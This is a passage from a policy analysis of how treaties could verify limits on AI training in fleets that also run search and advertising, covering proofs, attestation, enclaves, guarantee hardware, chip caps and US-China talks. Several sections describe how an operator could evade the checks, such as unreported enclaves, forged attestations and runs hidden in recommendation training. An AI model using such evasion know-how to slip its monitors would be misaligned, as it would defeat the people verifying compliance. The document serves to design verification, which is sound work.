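The estimate leaves out the context. Each token depends on all the earlier text in the conversation, so proving a token from scratch means proving the calculations for that text too. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, each proof takes ten thousand times as much computation, the fleet can prove about six tokens a day, and the operator can expect to hide 40 terabytes. The operator could avoid this extra computation by committing to the intermediate results that the chips store during a conversation and proving only the latest step. But each step produces about 30 kB of intermediate results, so a billion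 false steps could hide about 30 terabytes. Either amount is several times the size of a model with 6 trillion weights. To reduce it below 1 terabyte, the operator would have to use 3% to 4% of its serving capacity for proofs, or researchers would have to make proofs take much less computation.

Errors in the proof software are another concern, since past systems have had flaws that let someone prove a false statement without anyone noticing.

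Proofs may be more useful for declared training runs. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a system that would check the actual rounded arithmetic of a pre-training run while keeping the model's design secret. An operator could use it to prove that a run stayed below a FLOP ceiling. The researchers expect a proof of concept in about three years, with training slowed by less than 10%, but they list thirteen unsolved problems. Their design covers dense pre-training, in which every weight takes part in every step. A recommendation model uses only a few rows of its lookup tables for each example, so the design would have to be extended to cover Meta's GEM.

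### Can anyone freeze a search engine?

A chat assistant closely matches a frozen model, because its weights change only with a new release and everything else in a request is text. Search results and ads also depend on an index of web pages, the user's past behaviour, and weights that can change daily.

The operator can handle the index and the user's history by treating them as inputs. The 50 pages in the earlier search example add 0.5 MB, within the 2 MB limit, and a history of 1,000 past clicks at 100 bytes each adds only 0.1 MB. The replay needs the pages as they were when the query ran, so the operator would have to store every version of each page and record which versions each query used. As under a traffic cap, it would also have to rewrite programs that read directly from its data stores.

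The lookup tables of an advertising model might also count as inputs. At the 20 kB per ad assumed earlier, a request that ranks 100 ads would use 2 MB of rows. The operator could commit to the tables with a tree of hashes, which would let an auditor check one row without seeing the rest. The frozen model would then include only the weights outside the tables, which take up little space in Google's advertising models.

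The size of each update matters because any new commitment could bring in something forbidden, and the verifier sees only that the hash has changed. The table shows how long an operator would need to bring in 671 GB, the size of DeepSeek-R1 at 1 byte per weight, if it misused every update to do so. These figures assume 2 bytes per weight for the advertising models and 5 billion weights outside the embedding tables for a model like GEM.

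| What the operator recommits | Size | Daily commitments | Hourly commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-style advertising model, up to 300 million weights | 0.6 GB | 3 years | 47 days |
| Model like GEM, without its tables | 10 GB | 67 days | 3 days |
| Complete lookup tables | 5,000 GB | One update | One update |

A daily commitment is therefore fairly safe for a small advertising model but not for whole tables. If the tables count as inputs, the rack still holds terabytes of changing data, and replay would have to confirm that the model only looks up rows in them.

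The interval between commitments also limits reinforcement learning. Updating every few minutes means thousands of updates a month, while daily commitments would allow 30 and hourly ones about 720. But hourly commitments would give almost no protection, since this training probably tolerates delays of a few hours. A treaty could set different intervals for different models, such as a month for language models and a day for advertising models below a certain size. The audit cluster could check a model's size without revealing anything else about it.

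The verifier could also check where each update came from by starting with yesterday's weights, repeating the training on the day's click records, and comparing the result with today's weights. An update of 10²¹ FLOP takes about 70 chip-hours on the hypothetical chips, so the audit cluster could repeat the whole update. Repeating 1% of GEM's training would occupy about 40 GPUs, if Meta uses 4,000. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that proof-of-learning, which reruns segments of training much as Shavit proposed, still needs research and development.

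Exact repetition is harder for this kind of training than for a chat assistant. Lucid Computing warns that developers would have to redesign their systems to remove steps that run in no fixed order. If an operator let its chips update the shared tables whenever they were ready, the same clicks could give slightly different weights each time. Imposing a fixed order would slow training somewhat, and apparently no one has published a measurement of how much for a model of this kind.

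Proofs could also avoid the replay here. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) links hashes of the weights before and after each training step, checks that the step followed declared rules about data and settings, and combines all the steps into one short proof. That would supply the record of successive updates that an advertising model needs. But the method is for language models, and such proofs have not been used on models much larger than 13 billion weights, whereas GEM has trillions in its tables.

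### Who learns what

The taps reveal little about users because the verifier receives hashes, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to a message. A verifier could still guess a short message, such as a common search query, and check whether the hashes match. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it. The number of hashes may also show how much traffic a service has, which a competitor would like to know.

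Storage is a bigger privacy issue than the taps. The operator has to keep every record for as long as the treaty requires, including searches and messages it might otherwise delete. Cankaya expects storage to be technically possible for as long as anyone wants but notes that its legality would vary from case to case. Users' right to have their data erased, where they have one, could conflict with the treaty. Replaying an advertising update would also mean loading a day of users' clicks into the audit cluster.

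The design in Cankaya's working paper keeps all this data, even encrypted copies, inside the operator's facility. Machines from both sides repeat the same calculation and check each other, and only a result in an agreed format comes out. Such a facility could probably be built. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a report by the research organisation RAND, concludes that sealed facilities with one-way data links are possible with proven technology. However, the facilities in that report protect AI models from outside attackers, whereas the two parties inside an audit cluster would also distrust each other.

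Who is at risk depends on who supplies the replay machine. If the verifier supplies it, the verifier can be sure what the machine runs, but the machine handles the operator's weights and code and might leak them. Physical isolation could perhaps limit a hidden leak to about 1 kilobit per second for less than 1% of the site's cost. At that speed, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take 250 years, but stealing a 100 kB description of a new training method would take 13 minutes.

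If the operator supplies the machine, nothing needs to leak, but the verifier can check only what is visible from outside, such as sizes, hashes and the amount of computation. Compartmentalization needs only these outside checks, which makes it attractive for a search company, whose secrets are often small. The rules for weighing one ranking signal against another might fit in a few kilobytes, which a machine leaking 1 kilobit per second could send out in less than a minute.

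## Who vouches for the evidence when the operator designed the chip?

If a chip could prove which software it was running, both sides could avoid some of the recording and replaying. Many modern chips can already produce a signed statement of what they are running, called an attestation. How far a verifier can rely on it depends on who controls the signing keys, and Google controls them for the TPUs in its own data centres.

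### How attestation works

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written during a fellowship at MIRI that doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views, describes the process. In simplified form, it goes as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for it, so that anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
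2. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each program, from the basic start-up code to the application, and adds the hash to a running record.
3. The checker sends a random number. The chip signs the record together with this number, which shows that the report is new.
4. The checker traces the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate and compares the record with the value that approved software would give.

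The chip updates the record with the formula

new record = hash (old record, hash of the next program)

Later programs can add to the record but can't remove anything from it, so a change to any program gives a different final value.

Chips that support attestation usually also offer enclaves, protected areas whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. A cloud company can use an enclave to process a customer's secret data without seeing it, and the attestation shows the customer which program is handling the data.

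A valid attestation report doesn't show the program is harmless, so someone still has to read the code. The report also covers only what the chip measured. Gloria Z thinks gaps in the measurements are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, since an unmeasured setting can change what a program does without changing its hash.

### Who holds the keys?

The evidence depends on the manufacturer's certificate. Anyone who can certify a new key can, in principle, produce valid reports about software that never ran, even without a chip. The table compares an Nvidia GPU that a cloud company has bought with a TPU that Google runs for itself.

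| | Nvidia GPU in another company's data centre | TPU in Google's own data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who puts the key in the chip? | Nvidia | Google |
| Who certifies the key? | Nvidia | Google |
| Who checks the report? | The customer, or a user's device | Google's internal systems |
| Who has physical access to the chip? | The cloud company | Google |
| Who could forge a report? | Nvidia | Google |

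The cloud company would need Nvidia's help to forge a report, unless it stole a key or found a flaw in the chip. The main processor beside the GPU, usually from AMD or Intel, adds a signature from another firm. Apple uses this separation in its private AI service, which it began extending to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple requires at least two independent vendors to vouch for any component that an attacker could use to steal user data. It also keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service.

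### What Google and Meta already attest

Google's closest equivalent is Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025. Phones use it to send private data, such as messages or the contents of the screen, to Gemini models on TPUs. Google's announcement, *Private AI Compute*, advertises "one integrated Google tech stack", which may reassure customers but would worry a foreign inspector.

The phone encrypts its request with a public key that Google has built into the phone's software. Google's Keystore service holds the matching private key and decrypts the request only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the program that coordinates all the tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The other servers in the system also use these tokens to recognise one another. The verifier would therefore be relying on the system that assigns jobs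 to chips to confirm what those chips are running.

The servers that handle requests on the way to the TPUs run in AMD enclaves. The TPUs use Google's own protections, and its Titan security chip anchors the attestation, according to the company's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025).

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on it and found 11 weaknesses, none of which they rated above medium risk. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the system protects users well against a dishonest employee. But user data could reach outsiders if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". For example, Google could make Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server that copied the data elsewhere.

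Anderson and colleagues consider trust in the chip's designer unavoidable, because the designer could always build in a backdoor. In theory, two mathematical techniques could remove the need for that trust. One computes directly on encrypted data, and the other splits the work among several companies so that none of them sees the data. Both can now be used for simple jobs such as creating a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

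The audit depended on Google's cooperation. The consultants couldn't directly check whether crashed programs saved copies of their memory, so they watched over a shared screen while Google deliberately crashed three programs. Google published hashes of its server software, but in 2025 only its own staff and auditors with access to its internal systems could verify whether anyone had compromised a component. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has since opened the system further, with an updated brief, a public record of the server software and a new audit. Users' devices will also be able to check the software.

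Meta offers a similar service for WhatsApp, which can summarise a user's messages in an enclave. It runs on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, so outside companies hold the keys. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes an audit that found 28 problems, eight of them severe. One severe problem, listed in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), was that nothing guaranteed that an attestation was recent. NCC Group (2025) also reviewed the service and warned that the AMD and Nvidia protections are fairly new and have imperfect records. It concluded that outsiders could fully verify the service only if Meta open-sourced and attested to all the software.

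### A user's worry and a government's

A user of Private AI Compute mainly wants to know that no hacker or Google employee can read their messages, and attestation gives good evidence of that. A foreign government would suspect Google as a whole, possibly acting on orders from Google's own government, and NCC Group's assurance excludes that case.

Even an accurate attestation covers only one program on one machine, which is only part of what a government needs to know. Gloria Z notes that an operator could start a second enclave beside an approved one and use it for forbidden work. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, an unreported 1% of capacity could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days. In the imaginary fleet, 1% is 10,000 chips, which would need only seven hours for that run and 29 days for an improvement run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

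The protections also remove evidence that a verifier might want. Google designed Private AI Compute to keep user data only for as long as a request needs it, so a verifier would have nothing to replay later. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes plans for a lasting memory, but it is meant to help assistants across a user's devices, not to record how the chips were working.

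### Could inspectors build on today's enclaves?

Gloria Z argues that enclaves could eventually let inspectors check what a company's chips are running. Companies already pay to develop enclaves because customers want privacy, so governments would not have to force them to start from scratch. An inspector's software could check an attestation much as a phone does. The approved program could refuse to run unlisted models and log how much computation it used, without inspectors needing to see users' messages. If every chip in a data centre had to attest to an approved program, the operator would have no unexplained chips there.

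Gloria Z lists many serious objections. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by exploiting the way processors save time or by tampering with their voltage. A treaty violator would also have the machines in its own building, where it could attach equipment to the wires between a processor and its memory. Gloria Z considers these flaws fixable with enough testing. It is harder to bound the computation that the declarations leave out, or to trust the companies that create the keys. Gloria Z sees auditing hardware as the biggest problem, since outsiders can't inspect most of the design and manufacturing.

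In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne, who works on computing policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes a similar case for extending attestation to entire data centres. Aarne describes the current technology as a patchwork that needs further research and precise standards. A treaty could not require attestation without such standards, because the parties would not agree on what to require.

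Attestation is harder for a mixed fleet than for a service with one chat model. Google keeps tuning its training software, and inspectors would have to approve a new hash for each version. They could approve a general training program instead, but that program could train either an advertising model or a frontier model. To tell the two apart, the attestation would also have to cover the model's design, starting weights and data. Enclaves are therefore most useful for racks that serve a registered model, where the software and weights can stay the same for weeks.

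### A guarantee processor on every chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add new security hardware to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea and is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The second, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes two main components: a guarantee processor that collects data from the accelerator and checks whether its work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the processor from physical tampering. Different parties could design and make the two components. The hardware could be used to prove that a serving chip had not done any training, or the guarantee processor could prevent the chip from training at all.

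The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes three ways rival states could come to trust this hardware. They could examine an existing design, but commercial security features are usually designed to stop weaker attackers and depend on the manufacturer's other proprietary parts. They could design a new one together and justify every choice to each other, which would make a hidden flaw harder to introduce. Or each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock itself if their results differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a second set of security parts might raise the extra cost from perhaps 5% to 10%. The two processors would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, or several nested enclosures.

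International staff would also watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. As with random rack inspections, the chance of detection depends on the size of the batch. If inspectors sampled one device in 1,000, and the test recognised compromised chips, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000. They would almost certainly catch a batch of 32,000, enough for the reference run, but would have only a 7% chance of catching a single rack of 72, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling. Aarne and Petrie add that a single compromised device may be enough to get a powerful model out of the protected system.

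The proposal would come too late for chips already in use, because an operator can't easily add a guarantee processor to a finished TPU. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests building it into future accelerators, either as a separate small chip in the same package or as part of another chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 workshop where researchers discussed such hardware, and lists protection against tampering by states, privacy, cost and deployment time as open problems.

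On a TPU, the guarantee processor also relies on data from an accelerator that Google designed. If the accelerator reported false data, even an uncompromised guarantee processor would produce a wrong result. To prevent this, a foreign government would have to inspect how the two connect, which might reveal much of the TPU's design. In one proposed variant, the guarantee processor also encrypts the accelerator's data traffic. It would then handle that traffic itself, but it still could not monitor every calculation inside the chip.

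### Devices that each side trusts on its own

Cankaya, whose taps and replay machines the previous section described, argues that rival governments don't need a chip that both of them trust. Each side can use its own devices and check the other's results. Both sides have to inspect only simple parts, such as passive optical splitters and one-way optical links. These contain no logic, and either side could examine one in a laboratory at any time.

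Cankaya is pessimistic about trusting anything more complex. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits by changing the dopants, the impurities that control how transistors behave. The change would be hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would accept, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

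Cankaya's approach could also allow a verifier to replay work on Google's TPUs without trusting them. The verifier would own a small, simple computer that gave the TPU the recorded input but not Google's declared output, then compared the TPU's output with the declared one. As long as the TPU couldn't look up Google's records, it could match the declared output only by doing the calculation.

Devices outside the chip detect less, however. They miss a run that stays inside one group of chips, and they might miss data that an operator smuggled past them by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes jamming the radio signals and filtering the power lines. The verifier's equipment would also be in the operator's building, so it would need cameras or guards, and the operator could secretly rehearse attacks on copies of it. Cankaya replies that a government that wants to cheat secretly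 has to defeat every layer of checks at once, and one failure could expose it.

Outside devices would also be quicker to deploy. Cankaya wants a system that engineers could install within weeks or months, using mostly parts already on the market, whereas changes to AI chips take years.

### Does control of every layer help or hurt?

Google's control matters most to users and domestic regulators, who would gain more from a second company's signature than a rival government would. Nvidia and Google are both American, so China might fear that Washington could order both to deceive it. The United States would have the same doubt about any Chinese supplier that vouched for Baidu's chips. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on vendors based in one country. A second company would still help somewhat, because more people would have to keep the deception secret.

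Outside companies can also vouch for parts of a cloud service. DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, announced in June 2026 that it would attest to the integrity of confidential computing environments in Google Cloud, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026). That could make it harder for Google to secretly replace approved software. But the announcement doesn't describe inspecting the chips, so a foreign government would still have to trust Google's hardware.

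A company that controls every layer can add a check quickly. Google extended its hardware security to TPUs with the sixth generation because Private AI Compute needed it. A company that relied on Nvidia GPUs would have had to ask Nvidia for the same change. By default, Google's machines already check the signatures on their start-up software and can't join its production network if the check fails, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024). Google could extend this to require an attestation before any job starts on a TPU. That would close the gap left by unreported enclaves, unless Google made an exception.

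A verifier should therefore treat Google's attestations as detailed declarations and check them with its own devices. If Google attested that 8,300 racks ran only a registered chat model, a tap that recorded a checkpoint leaving one of those racks would contradict the attestation, and so would a power reading with the pattern of a weight update. To hide a forbidden run, Google would have to keep the attestations, traffic and power readings consistent for weeks, whereas with attestation alone it would only have to change software it already controls.

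Google's security circuits may also be easier to inspect than the rest of the TPU. Google Cloud says it uses two open-source security designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, for its Titan chips and for attestation inside processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest the same two projects as a possible basis for hardware that rival states could trust. Foreign engineers can already study the published designs, but they would still have to confirm that the chips in the racks match them, for example by examining a random sample in a laboratory.

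## What would governments and companies have to accept?

Outside devices can reveal a false attestation only if a treaty lets someone install them, so negotiators would have to bargain over access as well as technology. Baker and colleagues sort the possible checks into six layers. Three use equipment (security features in the chip, network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies). They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to get past all six. For now, they expect a state could probably get around the equipment. Whistleblower and staff interview programmes could start sooner.

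### Four arrangements for one fleet

The table compares four ways negotiators could combine these layers for the imaginary fleet of a million chips, using the costs from the earlier sections.

| Arrangement | Intrusion | Cost to the operator | Time to install | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage declarations with surprise inspections | Foreign inspectors stay at each large site and interview staff | Low, mostly staff time | Shortest, since it needs no new equipment | Training that inspectors mistake for serving; short improvement runs |
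| Sealed serving halls | Little, since the devices measure only the volume of data | Up to $1.9 billion a year in lost night-time training, plus new software | One to five years | Training inside one rack; anything on the 350,000 unsealed chips |
| Continuous checks on workload records | Greatest, since the operator stores every request and reruns samples | $4 million for taps at the edges, or $90 million to $700 million between groups of chips; about 5% of serving capacity | One to five years | Runs inside one large pod, until the results leave |
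| Limit on chip numbers | Least, since inspectors ignore what the chips do | Lost growth, or most of the fleet | Short, since inspectors already know how to count | Any training that fits on the permitted chips |

The estimates of one to five years rest on different assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume five years of serious effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed American–Chinese agreement, predicts that the monitoring technology will take one or two years. Its author has recommended grants to organisations that are building the technology, and so may be too optimistic. The longer estimate looks safer for a fleet this large, since nobody appears to have fitted a complete system to even one working data centre.

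A treaty might also arrive before the verification tools are ready. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed shut. The tools would let them reopen. A company that runs search on the same chips it uses for training therefore has more reason than a pure AI laboratory to want the tools ready early.

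Intrusive inspections would trouble governments as well as companies. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness that demonstrates compliance may also expose a state's secrets. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work. If such an agency rented chips in a mixed fleet, an inspector choosing racks at random would sometimes pick one the agency was using. Each government would also have to accept the kind of inspections it demanded of others. To send inspectors to Baidu's data centres, for example, the United States would have to allow Chinese inspectors into Google's.

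Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. They are especially cautious about devices that can enforce rules as well as check compliance, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. In a fleet that both runs a search engine and trains models, a device that could switch off a forbidden training run could probably switch off the search engine too.

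### Fewer chips, or limits on their work?

The case for a capacity limit is strongest where an operator can reassign chips quickly, because buying and installing more still takes months or years. Harack and colleagues add that, without another state's cooperation, a state can learn roughly how much the other is investing in chips and electricity but can't reliably learn what it computes. Chip supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

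A limit that ignores use, however, has to be low enough to make a forbidden run take too long even on every chip the operator owns:

largest fleet = chip-hours in the run / hours that the run must take

The table gives the result if governments want a training run to take at least a year. It leaves out machine failures and network limits, which would lengthen the runs.

| Size of run | Time on all one million chips | Largest fleet that would need a year |
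|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP (the reference run) | 3 days | 7,900 chips |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 29 days | 79,000 chips |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 9.5 months | 790,000 chips |

The main objection to capacity limits is that they could shut down ordinary services. The imaginary operator needs 600,000 chips at its busiest hour, so a limit of 7,900 would end nearly all of its search, advertising and assistant services. A limit set at the fleet's present size would leave those services alone and delay a run a hundred times larger than the reference run, but it would do nothing to prevent the reference run. The services could then grow only as chips and models became more efficient, and a company whose token count grew as fast as Google's would soon be constrained by the limit.

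William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the more than two dozen researchers behind an October 2026 working paper, propose in the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers stop making training-capable chips for about ten years. Manufacturers would instead make inference-only chips, which could run existing models efficiently but would be impractical for training new ones. A company could then add serving capacity freely, but recommendation models would be a problem because they have to keep training. In the imaginary fleet, the 200,000 chips that retrain them would wear out and could not be replaced unless the agreement made an exception.

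The United States has already tried to make such an exception in its export controls. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report from November 2026, describes a planned rule on foreign data centres that could rent computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. Sites with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s would need a licence, but the rule would not cover commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use. American officials therefore seem to think recommendation can be separated from the work that worries them. Somebody would still have to confirm that a customer was running a recommendation model, which is difficult when some of these models are as large as Meta's GEM.

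A capacity limit would also leave each side with fewer chips to use for frontier training if the agreement failed. Under a use-based limit, companies keep buying chips, and each side could move a much larger stock into frontier training within days of a collapse. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose plan Astral Codex Ten describes, has acknowledged this criticism and says that a limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than its own plan. It still prefers to let the number of chips grow and restrict improvements in training methods, because new methods, unlike chips, can leak to a secret project.

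### Chips outside the fleet

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In its "Plan A", the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through customer records and the visible size of large data centres, then move them to sites that the other country audits. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies would continue to train and sell models there, under a capability ceiling that both governments would raise together.

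The outcome depends on how many chips are hidden. The project considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. If the United States carries out the plan competently, the project estimates with 80% confidence that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving unambiguous evidence of a violation. Astral Codex Ten uses 1.5%, slightly above that range.

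Chips already escape existing controls. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025) summarises an estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. That wide range shows how little outsiders know. In the research mentioned earlier, Epoch AI could not trace 22% of the world's frontier chips to an owner. Many of those probably belong to ordinary companies that never announced their purchases, and a treaty would give inspectors better records, but 22% is still far above 1.4%.

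Hidden chips put a floor under what monitoring can achieve. If the checks slow forbidden training on declared chips by some factor, then

capacity left for violations = hidden share + declared share / slowdown

The table assumes the worst case, in which every declared chip in the world belongs to the violator. The slowdowns are Lucid Computing's estimates for sealed racks, 25 if the operator controls where the racks go and 350 if it does not.

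| Hidden share of chips | Slowed 25-fold | Slowed 350-fold | Slowed 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.39% | 0.2% |
| 1.4% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 22%, if every untraced chip were hidden | 25% | 22.2% | 22.1% |

If 0.1% of computing capacity is hidden, tightening the checks so that they slow a violation 1,000-fold instead of 350-fold halves the capacity available for it. If 1.4% is hidden, the same change makes little difference, and inspectors would do better to search for secret sites. Stricter monitoring of Google's declared racks is therefore worthwhile only up to a point, and nobody yet knows where that point is.

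Even 0.1% of the world's AI chips would be a large hidden stock. The project's scenario has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, so the hidden stock would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 280 million H100-hours. The smaller stock could finish it in about two months and the larger one in about four days, if the violator could connect and power the chips in secret.

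Plan A tolerates the risk of a hidden project because the declared developers keep advancing. A hidden project would have far less computing power for experiments, and Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That figure depends on the calculation's assumptions about how AI research speeds up. A treaty that froze models at their present level would offer less protection, because a hidden training run could overtake every declared model.

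### Disclosures that companies could start now

Members of the AI Futures Project also propose a smaller step. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each AI company to log all its jobs, including details such as each job's owner, chip type, chip-hours, model and data. The company would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI development needs such accounts, even a rule that only requires safety measures, because a company could otherwise ignore the rule on chips that auditors can't see.

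Companies would then shift chips from research that makes AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. In one example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to about 20%, while serving rises from 19% to 51%. In the blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. The cap would slow development but not stop it, since 15% of the imaginary fleet could still finish the reference run in 19 days. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the extra year to agree on something more durable.

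The log has categories for research, serving, internal inference and monitoring for misuse, which suit an AI laboratory better than a mixed fleet. Training for recommendation models would presumably count as research that doesn't improve capabilities, a category that takes 4% of computing power in the first example. In the imaginary fleet, recommendation training alone takes 20%, and a company could hide other work in a category that large.

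Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects from this category, chosen at random in proportion to their chip-hours. Suppose the operator hid the 90-day reference run among its recommendation training. The run would take up 16% of that work, so the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions concerned it would be

1 − (1 − 0.16)³⁰ ≈ 99%

On average, the operator would have to write convincing descriptions of recommendation work for about five of the 30 every two weeks, and the auditor would have to be able to tell when such descriptions were false.

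Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all chip-hours, it equals 60,000 chips in the imaginary fleet, enough to finish the reference run in 48 days. Such an audit could roughly enforce a cap on research but couldn't rule out a particular forbidden run.

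### Diplomacy up to December 2026

No government appears to have proposed checks on how companies use their chips. In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese government uses "AI". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists Scott Bessent's aims for the talks: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents.

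The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

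Specialists expect the talks to produce modest results. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suggests that the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations can support. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report incidents. Usage declarations would also need such rules, since a government can't share information that it doesn't collect.

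AI companies have gone further in their public statements. Nautilus reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to slow the training of new models so that safety measures could catch up, but that both governments have refused to regulate for that purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI promised the same. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Its auditors could in principle check chip-hour accounts if the companies agreed.

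### Could the politics work?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger isn't enough to produce a deal. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to research and time to catch up, but Washington would probably reject it for that reason. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Bessent's remark in November that American laboratories need to keep their lead supports the claim about Washington. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they argue that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

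Friedman also doubts that verification could remove the need for trust. Each side would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for classifying work. Plan A calls for monitoring about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, but the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other countries in the supply chain would have their own demands. The project's members give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

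Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), objects that Plan A details how to make computing visible but has no procedure for making decisions. A treaty on mixed fleets would need one almost immediately, because someone would have to rule on whether a new advertising model was too close to a frontier model while companies worth trillions of dollars waited for the answer.

Supporters reply that a plan can be useful before it is popular. Astral Codex Ten argues that large political changes happen in crises, when governments reach for whatever plan is ready. Public opinion might help, since an AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast (cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely, 2026). Harack and colleagues point to the late Cold War, when new ways to verify missile numbers widened the range of realistic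 agreements and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. That example also supports Friedman to some extent, since the two governments already wanted a deal.

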